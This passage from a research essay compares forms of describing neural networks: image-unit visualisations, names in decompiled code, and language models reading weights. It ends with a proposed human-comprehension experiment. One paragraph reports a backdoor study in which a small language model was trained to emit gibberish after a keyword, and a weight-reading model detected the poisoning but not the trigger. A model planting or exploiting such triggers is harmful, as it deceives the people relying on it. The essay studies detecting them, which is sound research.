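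This experiment shows that the same description can help people predict a model's output but make them worse at catching its errors. Measuring only prediction would have led to the wrong conclusion about the apartment model.

### What people can predict inside a network

Some researchers have tested descriptions of units inside trained networks, though only in image models. One way to describe a unit is to show the photographs that activate it most. Another is feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an artificial image to activate the unit as strongly as possible. The image shows what the unit responds to without whatever else happens to be in a real photograph, but it often looks like a strange, repetitive texture.

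In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) compared artificial images with photographs as ways to show people what activates a unit in a network. Participants studied images of one kind, then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit more strongly. Guessing would be right half of the time. Participants were right 82% of the time with artificial images and 92% with photographs, and they were also faster and more confident with photographs. When they saw only one example image, they were right 65% of the time with an artificial image and 73% with a photograph. The photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, worked better for both experts and lay people.

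Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the test to nine image models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units. Larger models and larger training sets didn't make units easier to predict, and none of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, which was nearly ten years old.

These are the best human tests of descriptions of a network's parts, but they only tested whether participants could tell strong activation from weak, which requires only a rough idea of the unit. As with automatic labels, a wrong idea such as "coffee" for Llama's "coff" feature would usually be good enough. The tests also don't show whether people know what a unit contributes to the network's answer.

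Recent work on language models offers even less evidence about what people understand. Researchers mostly have other language models score their labels or pick out the text that doesn't belong. The people who have predicted failures from a circuit, or changed a behaviour by editing a weight, developed the methods themselves and chose the examples. Their successes show that a description can be useful to the people who developed it, but not that anyone else could use it or that another form would have been worse.

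### What names add to decompiled code

Software engineers have long had to understand compiled programs, which have lost their comments and most of their names. A decompiler reconstructs readable code but has to invent replacements. *Decaf* (Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz, 2026) shows how this affects a short function that factors a whole number into two others.

| Version | Name of the function | Result for 12 | Result for 7 |
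|---|---|---|---|
| Original source code | createDimensions | 4 and 3 | 7 and 1 |
| Ghidra, a traditional decompiler | FUN_00101140 | 4 and 3 | 7 and 1 |
| LLM4Decompile, a language model | SplitBij | 4 and 3 | 3 and 2 |
| Decaf's preferred version | get_shape | 4 and 3 | 7 and 1 |
| A version Decaf ranked lower | get_image_size | 4 and 3 | 3 and 2 |

Ghidra's version is correct but hard to follow. Its variables have names like *iVar1*, and it uses a jump to a numbered label where the original just leaves a loop. The first language model's version is much easier to read, but it omits the check that the two factors multiply to the original number, so for 7 it returns 3 and 2. A reader who tried only 12 would miss this error and have no reason to prefer Ghidra's version.

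Decaf deals with this by generating many readable versions and compiling each one. Another language model then picks the version whose machine code best matches the original. On a standard test with names removed, 83.9% of Decaf's functions behaved correctly, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier system. But comparing machine code can't show whether the names are right. Decaf's preferred version describes the two numbers as the columns and rows of an image, although the original contains no reference to images.

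Good names help people understand code. In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend* (Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, 2017), 72 professional developers looked for defects in short pieces of code. They worked 19% faster on average when the variable names were whole words rather than letters or abbreviations. Only the names differed, so this study isolates their effect better than any comparison of decompilers.

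The structure of code also affects how well people understand it. In *Helping Johnny to Analyze Malware*, Yakdan, Dechand and colleagues (2016) tested a decompiler that simplifies the code's flow and improves some names. The 21 students and nine professional malware analysts in the study solved about three times as many tasks with it as with Hex-Rays, a leading commercial decompiler. The study doesn't show how much of this gain came from the names.

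Developers could still find defects in code with single-letter variables, though more slowly, so Wentworth's view that notation without names gives almost no understanding looks too strong. But these developers already knew the programming language and could guess what the code was for, whereas someone reading a network may not know what its parts represent at all.

### Language models that read weights

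In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT claimed in a blog post that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could identify what a small network did from its weights alone. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* reported that even a specialist would struggle to do this. That is plausible if the weights are shown as a list of numbers, but they can be shown in other forms.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights of four networks that play simple video games, and each model identified the right game in all 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the weights, both models did no better than chance.

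Goworek and colleagues studied networks trained on games, in which each first-layer weight belonged to a known cell of a 10 × 10 board and a known kind of object, such as the player or an obstacle. They combined the 32 weights from each input into one measure of their size and used it to colour the board. In these heatmaps, people can easily see the maze in Pac-Man, and the paddle in Breakout appears as a row along the bottom. An input that was never active in training keeps its small initial weights, so the map shows roughly where objects appeared. The map contains less information than the list of weights, but people can see the pattern without any calculation, as Larkin and Simon would expect. The researchers invited readers to guess three new games from such maps but reported no scores for people.

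On the new games, Astra had the same limitation as the maps, in that it identified where things were but not how they worked. In Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes, and it named the game in all three attempts, but it described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In another game, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the layout and movement almost perfectly but didn't identify the obstacles as the spaceship's shots, and it called the game Frogger.

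In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) made the task harder by removing such labels, so the prompt didn't name the images or the classes. Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights and gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights as text, rounded to three decimal places. Claude had no calculator or other tools and couldn't run the networks.

| What the network had learned | Its accuracy | What Opus 5.5 answered | Stated confidence |
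|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: photographs of animals and vehicles | 82.36% | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, with the outputs in a different order | 82.37% | CIFAR-10, with the usual order | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, with the weights shuffled | 7.78% | CIFAR-10, as a best guess | 45% |
| KMNIST: Japanese characters | 97.84% | MNIST, a set of handwritten digits | 80% |
| Photographs of fast food | 54.67% | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
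| SAT-6: satellite images of land | 99.57% | CIFAR-10 photographs of animals | 70% |

For the satellite network, Ahmed used a revised prompt that asked what the images showed and made naming a dataset optional. The model got none of the network's six classes right. It correctly linked a greenish feature to one output, but labeled that output "frog" when the correct label was "trees".

The network with reordered outputs best shows whether the model was reading the weights or relying on memory. CIFAR-10 normally has vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9, and Ahmed moved them to 2, 4, 5 and 7. The model found the group in its new position, so it was reading the weights. But it still named the classes by their usual order, and it misidentified all nine pairs of classes it interpreted, such as labeling automobile and truck as deer and horse.

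The model's calculations were often good. It worked out that one network had stopped training after about three steps, because it recognised running averages near 0.729. These averages start at 1 and keep 90% of their old value at each step, so if the new measurements are close to zero, the average after three steps is 0.9³, or 0.729. By its own account, the model read the first and last layers closely but only sampled the middle.

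Ahmed tested one model, mostly with one run per network, and notes that following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be impossible for any reader. The results therefore don't show what a model could do with tools. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) allowed numerical tools but restricted running the networks. On ten reading tasks, average scores ranged from 0.470 for DeepSeek v4-flash to 0.928 for GPT-6.1-sol, where 1 is perfect. Opus 5.5 scored 0.744. The three Claude models did no better than guessing at telling impossible repairs from difficult ones. Each score comes from one or two runs per task, and suspected rule violations counted as zero until someone reviewed them.

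### Why a machine's success is not a person's understanding

Someone who learns from Astra that a network plays Breakout knows what the network is for, but can't predict its next move any better than they could from the rules of the game. They also have to trust the answer, and such answers can be wrong. Opus 5.5 was 80% confident about the wrong set of handwritten characters, and its explanations cited real weights.

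Detecting that something is wrong is also different from knowing what it is. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two small language models, one of which they had trained to produce gibberish after a keyword. In all ten attempts, Astra picked out the model poisoned throughout its training, but it never found the keyword or described the behaviour. It mistook some rare tokens for the keyword. The weights for those tokens had probably changed because the tokens appeared in the gibberish.

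A language model helps people more by translating a network into a form they can read than by answering questions about it. Goworek and colleagues had Opus 5.5 and Astra separately rewrite a neural network that plays Breakout as a Python program. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 situations tested. They follow the ball's direction, calculate where it will land and move the paddle there, ignoring the bricks. A person can read such a program, predict moves with it and check those predictions against the network.

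But Astra had written this network itself, as a kind of compiled program. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, and it used 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. A network trained in the usual way on the same game used nearly all its weights. The experiment shows that a model can recover a program that someone put into a network, but not that ordinary training produces one. Nobody measured how well people understood the result.

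### An experiment with one network

A direct comparison needs a trained network with several accurate descriptions. The bracket network that Huang, Bakalova and colleagues decompiled, which allows four levels of nesting, would be suitable because it already has an extracted program and a matching state machine. Researchers could also summarise it in a sentence and draw a graph of its features. They could show its weights both as a list and as heatmaps, to separate the effect of the numbers from that of the layout.

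Each participant would receive one form of description, after the same amount of training in reading it. A control group would receive only examples of the network's inputs and outputs. Half of the people with each form would see meaningful names and the other half would see letters instead, which would show how much the names help and whether they help more with some forms than with others.

Everyone would answer the same questions:

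- Which symbols can come next after a given string?
- Which strings make the network refuse another opening bracket?
- What will happen if someone changes a particular value inside the network?
- What would you change to allow a fifth level?

The researchers would get the right answers by running or editing the network, not from any of the descriptions. One internal change could be to add a second start marker. The network uses this marker's share as its unit for counting brackets, so people who read the program could predict that two markers would raise the limit from four levels to eight. People who read the state machine or the sentence would have no reason to expect any change.

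Participants should be able to answer that a description lacks the necessary information. Otherwise, the researchers couldn't tell a reader who struggles with a form from one who correctly notices that something is missing. Some descriptions should also contain a deliberate error, such as a limit of five levels instead of four, and be shown with examples of the network's real behaviour. This would test whether a readable form makes people less likely to notice errors, as the visible weights did in the apartment experiment.

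If people answered 60% of questions correctly with one form and 75% with another, a test that asked each person one question would usually detect the difference with about 150 people per form. Asking each person several questions would reduce the number of people needed, but testing whether the effect of names differs between forms would increase it. The researchers should also repeat the test after participants have spent some time repairing the network, because the programmers in Pennington's study understood more about a program's purpose after they had changed it.
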